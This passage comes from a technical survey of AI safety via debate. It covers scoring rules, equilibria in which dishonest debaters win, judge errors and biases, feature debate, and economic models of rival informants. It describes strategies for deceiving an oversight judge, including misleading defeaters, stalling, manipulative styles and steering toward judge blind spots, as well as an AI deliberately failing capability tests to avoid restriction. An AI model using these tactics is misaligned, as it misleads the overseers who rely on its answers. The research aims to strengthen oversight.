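Demski chose a penalty of 2 because with a penalty of 1 the lie would be worth 1 − r, so a beaten debater would gain by lying unless defeat were certain. With a larger penalty L, a debater gains by lying only if r is below 1/L, but honest debaters face the same penalty. If the opponent has a probability h of answering an honest objection with a convincing lie, the objection is worth 1 − Lh. At L = 10, a debater who sees a 15% risk of such an answer does better to leave a falsehood unchallenged. The rule encourages honesty throughout only if h is always below 1/L and r is always above it.

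Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, raised this problem with Demski in a comment on the post. When h is above 1/2, the first debater can open with a lie, and the second will concede because it would probably lose points by objecting honestly. Both then score 0, just as they do when the first debater tells the truth and the second concedes, so no one can tell from the scores whether the first debater lied. Demski agreed that this was a serious flaw.

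The scores also don't add up to zero, so the test for untruthful equilibria in zero-sum games doesn't apply. Vojtěch Kovařík had argued against non-zero-sum scoring because it can give debaters a reason not to point out each other's mistakes. Suppose pointing out a flaw would raise a debater's chance of winning by 5% but has a 10% chance of confusing the judge. If both debaters lose when the judge is confused, the debater may do better to keep quiet.

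### Whether arguments end

Shah argued that a zero-sum verdict at the end of the debate would serve just as well as Demski's rule, and that what matters is whether arguments eventually run out. Consider a chain of five statements, each defeating the one before:

1. Alice gives a true answer.
2. Bob makes a misleading objection.
3. Alice exposes the objection.
4. Bob makes a misleading reply.
5. Alice makes a point that has no convincing answer.

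If the debate is long enough for all five statements, Alice wins. If it stops after four, Bob has the last word and the judge rejects the true answer. (A judge short of time may also reject a true answer because the supporting evidence doesn't fit into the debate.)

Shah distinguishes three cases:

- **Every argument ends within the debate's length.** The honest debater eventually makes a statement that nobody can defeat, so honesty always wins and is the only equilibrium.
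- **No argument ever ends.** Both the liar and the honest debater always have another reply, and the last speaker wins. Honesty is an equilibrium, but so are many dishonest strategies. If the debate stops with probability 0.1 after each turn, the current speaker has a 1/1.9, or 53%, chance of having the last word, whether or not it is telling the truth.
- **Most arguments end in time, but some don't.** Honesty usually pays, but in some debates a dishonest strategy does equally well.

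The rules of the debate partly determine which case applies. In Demski's example, an honest debater argues that 2 + 2 = 4 because 2 − 1 = 1, 2 + 1 = 3 and 1 + 3 = 4. The liar disputes none of these steps but argues that 2 + 3 = 6, so 2 + 2 must be one less, which is 5. When the honest debater asks which of its own steps is wrong, the liar replies that the argument behind them may be too large to search. The liar can support 2 + 3 = 6 with another false sum, and that sum with another, without ever reaching one that the judge can check.

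A designer can prevent this by requiring debaters to attack specific claims. Shah also suggests exploring both debaters' arguments in parallel, which doubles the work. Another commenter proposes that each debater commit to a complete tree of supporting claims, and that the opponent then pick the weakest claim or a branch that never reaches something the judge can check.

### Why no scoring rule is enough

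In Shah's second case, every argument, honest or not, has a defeater, so no scoring rule based on the judge's reactions can make honesty the only equilibrium.

To see why, suppose that the judge finds each statement either convincing or unconvincing, and that the scores depend only on these reactions. After any statement, true or false, the next speaker can defeat it, say something unconvincing, or concede. On the last turn, the speaker's options and the resulting scores are therefore the same whether the previous statement was true or false. So on the turn before, a true statement and an equally convincing false one lead to the same payoffs. The same reasoning applies to each earlier turn, back to the opening answer.

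A debater can therefore do as well by opening with a convincing lie as with the truth. For every equilibrium with a truthful opening, there is another in which the debater opens with a lie and the opponent responds as it would have responded to the truth. The argument doesn't depend on the size of the scores, so it applies to Demski's rule, a zero-sum verdict and every other rule of this kind.

Shah expects that in this situation either one debater will say something and the other will concede, or both will keep producing defeaters until the debate ends. The judge can't learn what is true from either pattern.

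### What could break the symmetry

The result depends on true and false statements giving the debaters exactly the same options. One way to break this symmetry is to have some honest arguments end in a fact the judge can check with certainty, such as the version number in the code-review debate. This helps only with questions where the honest argument can reach such a fact before the debate ends.

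The judge could also be somewhat harder to convince of falsehoods than of truths. Suppose Bob's best attack succeeds against 90% of false answers and 80% of true ones, and the winner takes 1 point from the loser. Alice then expects −0.8 from a false answer and −0.6 from a true one, so she should always tell the truth. But the judge would still reject 80% of her true answers, so breaking the symmetry can make honest answers the only equilibrium without making the verdicts reliable.

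The developer can also use information from outside the debate. Suppose the developer knows the true answers to 1% of the questions and deducts 1 point for each false answer to them. If the debaters can't tell which questions these are, and lying and honesty otherwise score the same, a debater who always lies could gain an average of 0.01 points per debate by always telling the truth. This is enough to rule out lying in an exact equilibrium, but if training stops while gains of 0.01 remain, the debater could still be lying. Demski considers a hypothetical tool that detects deceptive reasoning inside a model, which would let the developer penalise lies directly.

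Demski's main reply to Shah is that dishonest defeaters are probably harder to find than honest ones, even if a clever enough adversary could find a convincing reply to anything. Whether this makes honesty the only equilibrium again depends on how much the debaters can search. If an honest defeater takes 1,000 attempts to find and a dishonest one takes 100,000, a debater limited to 10,000 attempts can find only the honest one. Honest arguments then end in practice, and honesty can be the only equilibrium of this restricted game. With a million attempts, the debater can find both, and the symmetry between honest and dishonest arguments returns.

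For debaters without such limits, Demski accepts that nothing distinguishes an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one, so his argument concerns only the path of training. If honest defeaters are easier to find, debaters may become good at honesty first. Small experiments with lying would then fail because the lies would be clumsy, and a debater might have to learn to lie well in a single training step before lying improved its score. Demski says it would be hard to become confident in the assumptions behind this argument. He also concludes that the argument weakens the case for his scoring rule, because if lies are hard to find during training, debaters can't keep arguing dishonestly forever under an ordinary zero-sum verdict either.

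### Judges who are usually right

A judge who only has to be right more often than not seems easier to find. In the two-answer game, such a judge makes honesty the only equilibrium if the judge is more likely to be right than wrong on every question, not just on average.

Taking a majority vote over repeated judgements reduces random errors but worsens systematic ones, because it makes the answer that judges tend to favour more likely to win. With 101 independent judges, the majority is right about 98% of the time if each judge has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 2% of the time if each has a 40% chance.

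*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) relies on this kind of repetition. It studies computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction of human answers change, and suggests achieving this by rephrasing questions or taking a majority among several people. This works only if the errors are reasonably independent.

AI judges often make the same errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within juries of Qwen3 models on one benchmark, and 0.66 to 0.71 within juries of MiniMax models. At a correlation of 0.7, an unlimited number of judges would reduce the random variation in the vote no more than 1.4 independent judges would. Mixing model families didn't make the errors independent.

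*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI judges on little-known scientific and technological topics. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When the researchers grouped human judges and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

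The results for AI judges were mixed, and enlarging panels from three to seven didn't reliably help. In seven-member panels that discussed the debate, some judges held a view that was in the minority. When all members were copies of the same model, 16.5% of these judges who had the right answer abandoned it, while only 8.6% of those who had the wrong answer corrected it. In panels with different models and personas, 11.1% abandoned a right answer and 27.8% corrected a wrong one. The design doesn't show whether the models or the personas caused the difference.

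Carro and colleagues also instructed some AI judges to begin with a false belief about the topic. Among these judges, Claude Sonnet 4 went from 13.1% correct before the debate to 8.1% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. Even the improved judge was wrong on about four questions in five, so a debater who knew of its false belief would do best to lie. (The judges may partly have been following the instruction to hold that belief.)

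### Judges who are wrong in systematic ways

A debater can exploit a judge's errors if it can predict them. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* with 369 people. Each person read one AI-written debate about a detective story and chose the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or repeated emphasis on an early point. That side accused the real culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others.

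Manipulation moved verdicts towards the side using it by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This shift could take a judge who sides with the truth 55% of the time down to about 46%, which is low enough to make lying the better strategy. The study was too small to establish an effect for any one style of manipulation. Only 30% of participants correctly identified the manipulative side, and they chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other participants.

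The researchers kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way, so an arbitrary attempt at manipulation would probably have a smaller effect. But training also selects for whatever sways the judge, and can do so from far more variations.

Participants were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This difference is harder to interpret because there were only four stories and each had a fixed speaking order, so the comparison is between two stories and two others that may have differed in difficulty.

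A low average error rate gives little protection if debaters can choose where the judge's errors occur. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that optimisation concentrates an AI system's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. A judge who is wrong on 1% of ordinary questions could be wrong in almost every debate if a dishonest debater can steer the debate towards that 1%.

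Geoffrey Irving proposes a partial remedy in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from the UK AI Security Institute. He assumes that human answers are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues for a claim and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may choose up to a fraction ε of the questions and replace the human answers to them with whatever he likes.

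If Alice's claim is false, Bob can select the questions that people get wrong and supply the right answers. Alice then loses, as she would against a judge who never erred. If her claim is true, Bob can likewise replace correct answers with false ones. Irving concludes that with unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice can win exactly when her argument can withstand errors on any fraction ε of the questions.

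For example, suppose Alice's claim is true if people answer "yes" to at least 50 of 99 questions, and ε is 10%, so Bob can change nine answers. If 66 answers are "yes", Alice still has 57 after Bob's changes and wins. If 55 are "yes", she drops to 46 and loses, even though her claim is true. If her argument needed all 99 answers to be "yes", Bob could defeat it by changing one.

The result also depends on which questions count toward the total when calculating the fraction. If the total is a million everyday questions, an ε of 0.01% lets Bob change 100 answers, enough to overturn all 99 that matter to Alice. A commenter on the post makes a similar objection about debates over whether a particular computer program ever stops. Bob could change all the answers relevant to that program, because they are a tiny fraction of the answers about all programs.

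The alternative is to count only the questions that trained debaters ask people. The developer can observe these, but the debaters may steer towards strange questions on which people are wrong much more often. In either case, UK AISI describes the limit on human error as an assumption.

It is also unclear how a developer would choose ε without knowing the right answers. The discussion under the post includes two suggestions. Developers could give some questions to larger teams of experts with more time and compare the answers. Or they could raise ε until debates stop producing useful results and then lower it slightly. The second method sets ε by how much usefulness the developer is willing to lose, which may have little to do with how often people are wrong.

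In practice, Bob's set of questions would be too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. The protocol would ask Cliff about each question separately, resetting him every time, and test him on a random sample to check that he doesn't reject too many. Cliff would have to work out in advance which human answers to distrust, and Irving says this could be very hard. Debaters with limited computing power can guard only against sets of errors they can describe efficiently, and Irving isn't sure how much of the guarantee would still hold.

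## Debates too short to present all the evidence

A judge who never errs about a single fact can still reach a false verdict if the debate ends before the debaters reveal the important facts. Kovařík and Carey study this problem in *feature debate*, a simple version of their general debate game. The world is a list of facts, called features, each with a value between 0 and 1. A question asks for a number between 0 and 1 that depends on these facts, such as the probability that a program is safe. Each debater gives an answer. The debaters then take turns revealing true facts until each has revealed N, with a coin toss deciding who goes first. They may reveal irrelevant facts, for example when they have no useful ones.

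The judge starts with the right probabilities and updates on each fact by Bayes' rule, but ignores that the debaters chose which facts to reveal. Let m be the judge's final estimate, and let the debaters' answers be a₁ and a₂. The first debater's payoff is

u = |m − a₂| − |m − a₁|,

and the second debater's is −u. Each debater therefore loses the distance between its own answer and the judge's estimate, and gains the distance between its opponent's answer and the estimate.

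### The interval of optimal answers

Suppose the first debater gave the higher answer. A higher estimate never hurts it and never helps its opponent, so it pushes the estimate up while its opponent pushes it down. The result can depend on who speaks last, because the last speaker picks its final fact knowing everything the other has revealed. Let L be the estimate under optimal play when the debater pushing down speaks last, and H the estimate when the debater pushing up speaks last. Speaking last is never a disadvantage here, so L is at most H.

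The coin toss makes both orders equally likely, which gives the first debater an expected payoff of

½(|L − a₂| + |H − a₂|) − ½(|L − a₁| + |H − a₁|).

If an answer lies between L and H, its distances to the two ends add up to the width of the interval, H − L. If it lies outside, they add up to the width plus twice its distance from the nearer end. The widths cancel, and the expected payoff is simply

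(distance of a₂ from the interval) − (distance of a₁ from the interval).

Any answer inside the interval is therefore optimal, whatever the opponent says, and any answer outside it is worse. There is only one equilibrium answer if L equals H, but there are many if the interval is wide, and the debaters' expected payoffs are 0 in every equilibrium. For example, if L is 0.2, H is 0.7 and the truth is 0.3, both debaters might answer 0.3, but they might equally both answer 0.7. The worst equilibrium error is the distance from the truth to the farther end of the interval, which is 0.4 here.

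### One argument too few

If the answer depends on at most N facts, every equilibrium is truthful. Either debater can reveal all the relevant facts by itself, so neither can stop the judge from reaching the truth, and L and H both equal the true answer. Each debater needs enough turns to do this alone because its opponent can spend every turn on trivia.

The guarantee can fail once the answer depends on N + 1 facts. Suppose a program is safe only if it passes five independent checks, each of which a program passes half the time. This program has passed all five, so the right answer is 1, but the judge initially gives it a 1/32 probability of being safe. With three arguments each, one debater reveals three passes and the other reveals irrelevant facts. Two checks remain unseen, so the judge's final probability is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, regardless of who speaks first. The only equilibrium is for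 both debaters to answer 1/4. A debater who truthfully answered 1 against an opponent answering 1/4 would lose 0.75. The equilibrium answer rises to 1/2 with four arguments each and reaches 1 only with five.

The debate still moves the judge in the right direction, and the error occurs only for programs that pass every check. If a program fails any check, the debater arguing against it reveals the failure and the judge correctly ends at 0. Averaged over all programs, the error is 1/32 × 3/4, or about 0.02. The protocol therefore does well on the average standard but fails badly on the strict standard, which requires the truth in every possible world.

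With facts that vary continuously, the error can be as large as 1. For example, the question might be whether N + 1 dials, each of which can stand anywhere between 0 and 1, all stand at exactly 1. The judge gives this a probability of zero as long as one dial remains unseen, even if every dial seen so far stands at 1.

Averaging doesn't help with questions about whether an odd number of facts are true (XOR questions). If each fact is true half the time, the last unseen fact is as likely to change the answer as not, so the judge's estimate stays at 1/2 until every relevant fact has been revealed. When there are more than N relevant facts, a debater can always keep the estimate at 1/2, and 1/2 is the only equilibrium answer, which gives an error of 1/2 in every world. This verdict doesn't mislead readers who take it to mean that the debate didn't settle the question.

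A judge who expects most facts to be false can do much worse on the same kind of question. Suppose there are ten relevant facts, the judge gives each a 1% chance of being true, and all ten are true. Because the judge expects the unseen facts to be false, each new true fact flips the estimate from near 0 to near 1 or back. The last speaker can therefore choose where the estimate ends up by revealing either another relevant fact or a piece of trivia. With three arguments each, L is about 0.07 and H about 0.93, and every answer in between is an equilibrium answer. The true answer is 0, because ten is even. Such a world comes up once in 10²⁰ cases if the judge's probabilities are right, but Kovařík and Carey point out that this kind of behaviour could become normal if the probabilities are wrong.

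### Stalling

A debater can also use up its opponent's turns. Suppose a coder needs three turns to show that a program works, and each side has five. The reviewer truthfully reveals that the server runs a library version with a serious known flaw. The judge now thinks the program is much less likely to work, so the coder has to use a turn to reveal that the company has patched its copy. The reviewer then raises another real problem that has also been fixed. After three such problems, the coder needs six turns but has only five, so it must either leave its case incomplete or leave a problem unanswered.

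In Kovařík and Carey's construction, each problem and its fix are equally unlikely, so neither affects the judge's estimate until a debater mentions the problem. They also describe a harsher version in which each problem takes k turns to explain away. A dishonest debater can then raise d problems in d turns without saying anything false, while the honest debater needs dk extra turns to answer them.

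### When the only equilibrium answer is wrong

People make many everyday decisions by adding up pros and cons. Kovařík and Carey model this as debate with independent evidence, where each fact bears on a yes-or-no claim separately from the others. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Because the facts are independent, their effects on the log-odds add up. A fact of strength 3 in favour of the claim adds 3, which multiplies the odds by about 20, and a fact of strength 1 against it subtracts 1, which divides the odds by about 2.7.

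Each debater does best by revealing its N strongest facts, and the total is the same whoever speaks first. L therefore equals H, and there is exactly one equilibrium answer. Its log-odds are the judge's initial log-odds, plus the total weight of the N strongest facts in favour, minus the total weight of the N strongest against.

Suppose one fact of strength 3 supports the claim, five facts of strength 1 count against it, and the judge starts at even odds. Together, the facts give log-odds of 3 − 5 = −2, so the true answer is a probability of 0.12. The debater arguing for the claim has only one useful fact and fills its remaining turns with trivia.

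| Arguments each | Judge's final log-odds | Only equilibrium answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 3 − 3 = 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 3 − 4 = −1 | 0.27 |
| 5 or more | 3 − 5 = −2 | 0.12 (the truth) |

When each debater gets only one argument, the many small objections to the claim don't fit into the debate, so both debaters say the claim is probably true when it is probably false. A debater who gave the true answer against an opponent answering 0.88 would lose 0.76. The facts and the arithmetic are correct, and better training could not lead to a different equilibrium because there isn't one.

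Allowing irrelevant facts affects how many arguments the debaters need. If the judge refused such facts and the debaters had to keep talking, three arguments each would be enough, because the six turns would bring out all six facts. The debater arguing for the claim would have to reveal two of the facts against it.

An overseer can sometimes tell how far off the judge might be. If each debater presents its strongest facts first, none of its remaining facts is stronger than the last one it presented. In the example, the judge's log-odds are 1 after each side has made two arguments. The supporting side has already resorted to trivia, so it has no relevant facts left, and the opposing side's last fact had strength 1. If the overseer knows that only three relevant facts remain unheard, the full evidence must give log-odds between −2 and 1, or a probability between 0.12 and 0.73. The overseer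 can also stop the debate early once the losing side can no longer push the estimate past the midpoint between the two answers. But the order of the facts doesn't change the total, so the payoffs give debaters no reason to present their strongest facts first, and the designer would have to require it.

### Checking for a last-mover advantage

An outside observer can detect a wide interval from the advantage of speaking last. If two debaters give different answers inside the interval, the second speaker can expect to gain the difference between the answers, and the first to lose as much. One end of the interval must be at least half its width from the truth, so a large last-mover advantage means that some equilibrium has a large error. As a rule of thumb, Kovařík and Carey suggest that if reversing the speaking order makes a significant difference, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting.

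This works only if the debaters give different answers, because two debaters who agree get 0 in either order. A designer can assign one debater the answer 0 and the other the answer 1, then run the debate twice, reversing the order the second time. If both debaters play well, the judge's final estimate changes by the width of the interval. In the XOR example with ten true facts, the estimate would move from about 0.07 to 0.93, so some equilibrium must be wrong by at least 0.43.

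Passing the test shows much less than failing it, because a debate can pass and still reach a wrong answer. When the evidence is independent, the speaking order makes no difference, but the only equilibrium answer can be 0.88 when the truth is 0.12.

Real debates do show order effects. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four language models debate 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge and three turns per debater. When the debaters spoke in sequence, the judge significantly favoured the one who spoke second. These questions have no agreed right answer, so the experiment can't measure how much the effect reduces the judge's accuracy.

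Human judges in the detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues instead favored the side that spoke first. In the debates without manipulation, they were right 75% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 32% when it spoke second. Feature debate can't produce a first-mover advantage, because its judge gives a fact the same weight whenever it appears. Such an advantage would suggest that the judge anchors on whatever it hears first, which a longer debate wouldn't necessarily correct.

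### How much longer debates help

A short debate can come close to the truth if a few facts matter much more than the rest. Suppose the most important fact can change the answer by at most 1/2, the next by at most 1/4, and so on. Once a debater reveals the N most important facts, the remaining facts together can change the answer by at most 1/2ᴺ, so the error in every equilibrium is at most 1/2ᴺ. With seven arguments per debater, the error is below 1%.

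Kovařík and Carey prove a bound for a harder case in which each argument reveals only one binary digit of a fact, starting with the first. One bit might show that a fact's value is above 1/2, and the next that it is above 3/4. They assume that the answer is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a small change in the facts can change it only by a proportionately small amount. Here the weights on the facts are again 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, multiplied by a constant K. Either debater can then narrow down the important facts by itself, spending more bits on the heavier ones. After 1 + 2 + … + n arguments each, the error is at most

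K(n + 2) / 2ⁿ⁺¹.

With K = 1, ten arguments each bring the bound to about 0.19, and 45 bring it to about 0.01.

The bound is useful only when importance falls off this quickly. In the five safety checks example, even the check with the least weight can change the answer from 1 to 0, so K must be 32. The bound for three full facts each is then 32/8 = 4, which is too large to constrain an answer between 0 and 1.

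In feature debate, more time always helps eventually if the number of relevant facts is finite, because each side runs out of relevant things to say. More time can do harm if the supply of persuasive evidence never runs out. In Sornwanee's model, each piece of evidence for a false answer raises its score with the judge by 1, while each piece for the true answer raises its score by 1 + λ. Suppose λ is −0.1, so the true answer is slightly harder to support, but it starts 2 points ahead. The true answer wins a debate of 10 rounds, but the false answer draws level after 20 and wins any longer debate.

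Experiments with people leave the effect of length uncertain. Early tests found that short debates didn't help judges answer reading-comprehension questions, but *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found an improvement on questions from the same set. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that the 2023 researchers attributed the difference to three changes: judges decided when the debate ended, couldn't read the story themselves, and could question the debaters. Because all three changed together, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

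### False facts and larger claims

Feature debate assumes that debaters never lie about facts. Kovařík and Carey justify this by arguing that the opponent would point out a lie, and the judge, who can check one fact per debate, would check it and penalise the liar. This works only if the opponent can still object after the last argument. Otherwise, the last speaker can lie safely unless the judge happens to check the right fact. If each debater makes three arguments and the judge checks one of the six at random, the judge will catch the lie one time in six. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* predicts that penalties for exposed lies will become more useful as debaters get stronger, but notes that a dishonest debater may convince the judge that the honest one lied.

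The rule that debaters may state only single facts is more restrictive. In ordinary debate, someone can say "all five checks passed" and challenge the opponent to name one that didn't. If the opponent names one, the judge can settle the matter by looking up that check, instead of hearing five arguments. Kovařík and Carey themselves think such high-level claims are critical to debate's success.

On an XOR question about 1,000 facts, the judge's estimate in feature debate stays at 1/2 unless each debater has at least 1,000 turns. With the cross-examination method of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice records whether the running count of true facts is odd or even at each of 999 steps, and the judge needs to read only about 13 bits to check the step that Bob disputes.

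Debaters can deal with stalling in a similar way, by making larger claims. The coder can claim that every known problem with the server has a fix, and the reviewer then has to name one that doesn't. So the examples that defeat feature debate are not evidence against protocols that allow such challenges. The difficulty remains for questions that nobody can split into parts a judge can settle separately, because the debaters would still have to show the judge all the relevant evidence.

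### Judges who ignore selection

A judge could also draw conclusions from what a debater leaves out, as sceptical audiences do in economists' models. Feature debate assumes that the judge doesn't do this, which may be close to how AI judges behave. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) gave language-model judges a verdict for conflicting evidence, which explicitly covered claims that are literally true but leave out important context. The judges used this verdict and the one for insufficient evidence less often than they should have.

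Some later work keeps the naive judge but changes the rules. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) studies two advocates who want to move a decision in opposite directions. Each has its own pool of true observations, which it can withhold but not alter. The audience averages whatever it sees. The designer gives each observation a weight before anyone knows its value, and if an advocate withholds the observation, that weight goes unused.

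In their example, a fifth of the observations are 9 and the rest are 4, so the correct average is 5. One advocate reveals only its 9s and the other only its 4s. If each can move all of its weight onto the observations it reveals, 9s and 4s count equally and the audience estimates 6.5. If the weight on unrevealed observations lapses instead, the first advocate uses only a fifth of its weight and the second four fifths. The audience then sees 9s and 4s in their true proportions and estimates 5.

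A debate with a fixed number of turns works like the arrangement with movable weights, because a debater can use every turn for its most favourable facts, however rare they are. Lapsing weights remove this advantage, and Cao and Sun prove that all Nash equilibria lead to the same decision when both advocates know both pools. That decision is reliably correct only when the pools are large, so the rule helps little when the judge has time for only six facts. The rule also wastes some information, and their formula implies that the audience in the example needs about 36% more observations than it would with full disclosure.

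In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) need very few facts because the judge commits to an unusual rule in advance. For example, a politician asks two economists whether past increases in the minimum wage went with higher or lower productivity. 32 historical cases support one side and 8 support the other, but the politician has time to check only four from each economist. Both can supply four good cases, so the politician could not tell which side has more support by simply weighing them.

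The better-supported side can put together 35,960 sets of four cases, and its opponent only 70. The politician picks about 1 in 220 of all possible sets at random and announces them as "highlighted". A highlighted set beats one that isn't, and the politician has decided the winner between each pair of highlighted sets in advance by coin toss. The opponent will usually have no highlighted set. The better-supported side will have about 160, almost certainly including one that beats anything its opponent can offer. If the economists know each other's cases, the better-supported side wins at least 99.99% of the time. The game between them is zero-sum, so this holds in every equilibrium.

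The rule counts the cases on each side regardless of strength, so it would favour five weak arguments over one decisive one. Debaters must also be able to search a huge table of possible sets for a winning choice.

Feature debate still assumes that both debaters know all the facts. Cao and Sun show that, under some further conditions, including equal weights within each pool, the decision still approaches the correct one as the pools grow even if each advocate sees only its own observations. Heckett and Conitzer use a simpler rule for this case. The politician publishes a random ranking of all the possible sets for each side, and whoever submits the higher-ranked set wins. Each economist should then submit its highest-ranked set, whatever the other does. The weaker side wins only if it holds the highest-ranked set of all, which has a probability of 70 in 36,030, or about 0.2%.

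## Rival informants in economic theory

Economists usually assume a shrewder decision-maker than the judge in feature debate. In their models, informants know something that the decision-maker doesn't, and each informant wants a particular decision. The decision-maker knows this and draws conclusions from what they say and leave out. Whether every equilibrium is informative depends largely on what the decision-maker can check.

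### Evidence that nobody can forge

Hard evidence is evidence that an informant can withhold but not forge. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that even a single self-interested informant may reveal all of its hard evidence. Economists call this argument unravelling.

Suppose a seller's product has quality 1, 2 or 3, each equally likely. The seller can show a certificate that proves the quality, or say nothing. The buyer pays the expected quality, so the seller wants the buyer's estimate to be as high as possible.

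1. If every seller stays silent, the buyer's estimate is 2. A seller with quality 3 does better by showing the certificate.
2. Silence now means quality 1 or 2, so the buyer's estimate after silence falls to 1.5. A seller with quality 2 now does better by showing the certificate.
3. Silence now means quality 1, and the buyer knows the quality in every case.

Every equilibrium has this outcome. If sellers of two or more qualities stayed silent, the buyer would estimate their average quality, and the best of them would gain by showing the certificate. If only sellers with quality 2 stayed silent, those with quality 1 would copy them. So only sellers with quality 1 can stay silent in equilibrium.

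The argument works only if the buyer is sure that the seller has a certificate. Suppose 10% of sellers at each quality level have none. Sellers with quality 2 or 3 still show a certificate if they have one, but those with quality 1 can now stay silent and be mistaken for sellers without one. The buyer's estimate after silence is (0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 1) / 0.4 = 1.25, so the buyer overestimates the worst products.

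In *Strategic Information Revelation*, Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura (1990) give conditions for full disclosure when several players can reveal private information before competing. The two main conditions are that each player can prove its type is no lower than it really is, and that each player always benefits when the others think its type is higher. If the seller in the example instead wanted the buyer's estimate to be as close to 2 as possible, there would be an equilibrium in which every seller stays silent and the buyer learns nothing.

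An AI system might have such a preference if it wanted to look capable enough for a developer to deploy it, but not so capable that the developer restricted it. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) treat capability as a kind of hard evidence, because a system can deliberately fail a test but can't pass one that is beyond it. In one of their examples, a developer tests a system and then decides which actions to permit. If more capable systems have goals closer to the developer's, the developer can do as well as if it knew each system's capability and goals. If more capable systems have goals further from the developer's, the developer can do no better than to permit the same actions whatever the result. They leave robust full implementation to future work, which would mean finding rules under which every equilibrium gives the wanted outcome.

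### How a rival replaces a suspicious listener

Unravelling also requires the buyer to treat silence as bad news. A naive buyer, like the judge in feature debate, would still estimate the quality at 2 after silence, so sellers with quality 1 would profit from saying nothing. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) showed that competition between informants can make up for this naivety.

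If a rival holds the same certificate and wants the buyer's estimate to be as low as possible, the rival gains by showing it when the naive buyer's estimate is too high, and the seller gains by showing it when the estimate is too low. So the estimate can't be wrong in equilibrium, even if the buyer doesn't understand anyone's motives. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) state more generally that full revelation is the only equilibrium if, whatever the truth is, some informant wants it known.

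This is the most encouraging result for debate in the economic literature, but it assumes that one informant can prove the whole truth. A debater in feature debate can't do that if the debate has too few turns.

Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, showed that informants with conflicting interests need to prove much less than this. Suppose the seller now has no certificate and only claims a quality. The rival can't prove the true quality, but has documents that can refute any false claim. The buyer's fixed rule is to believe the seller's claim unless the rival refutes it, and in that case to assume quality 1.

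If the true quality is 2 and the seller claims 3, the rival will refute the claim and the buyer will assume 1. Claiming 1 would also lead the buyer to estimate 1. The seller therefore claims 2, which the rival can't refute. The same reasoning gives the right estimate for the other two qualities, so the buyer reaches the truth in every equilibrium between the seller and the rival. If the true quality is 1, the seller may lie, but the rival will refute the lie and the buyer will estimate 1.

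The reviewer in the code-review debate resembles this rival, because the version number undermines the coder's argument without proving what the code does. But the buyer's rule works only because the rival can never refute a true claim, so Shah's objection that misleading refutations may also be convincing still applies.

### Talk that nobody can check

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that offer no proof and have no direct effect on the speaker's payoff. Every cheap-talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the informants say nothing useful and the decision-maker ignores them. Anil and colleagues describe a similar equilibrium between a prover and a verifier. Adding more informants doesn't remove the babbling equilibrium.

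Adding a rival informant can create informative equilibria. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, study a decision-maker who consults two perfectly informed experts in turn. Each expert wants a decision somewhat higher or lower than the one best for the decision-maker. Hearing the second expert helps if the two are biased in opposite directions, but never if they are biased in the same direction. Even with opposite biases, no equilibrium reveals everything when each expert speaks only once, but full revelation can become an equilibrium when the experts are allowed a rebuttal.

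Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, showed how to get full revelation when the decision has more than one dimension. Suppose a city wants to build a station in the best place for its residents. Alice and Bob both know where that is, but Alice would like the station one kilometre further east and Bob would like it one kilometre further north. The city asks Alice only how far north to build and Bob only how far east. If Bob answers truthfully, Alice can't affect the east–west position, and her preferred north–south position is the same as the city's. She therefore tells the truth, and Bob does too for the same reason.

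This wouldn't work if Bob wanted the station further west. Both would then be biased along the same line, and the city could trust neither of them about the east–west position. Two debaters competing for a verdict are in this situation, because whatever helps one hurts the other.

The problem is worse when the verdict must be yes or no. Suppose Alice always wants "yes", Bob always wants "no", both know the truth, and the decision-maker can check nothing. For any fixed rule for turning their statements into a verdict, Alice and Bob play the same zero-sum game whatever the true answer is, much as in Shah's case where every argument has a defeater. The game has only one value, so the probability of a "yes" verdict is the same either way, and the verdict carries no information about the truth in any equilibrium.

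In *Competition in Signaling*, Vaccari (2021) considers informants who agree about clear cases and disagree about closer ones. With cheap talk and a choice between two options, there is still no equilibrium in which the decision-maker always chooses correctly. When two reports conflict, the decision-maker knows that at least one is false, but has no third option that would punish both informants.

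### Experiments chosen in advance

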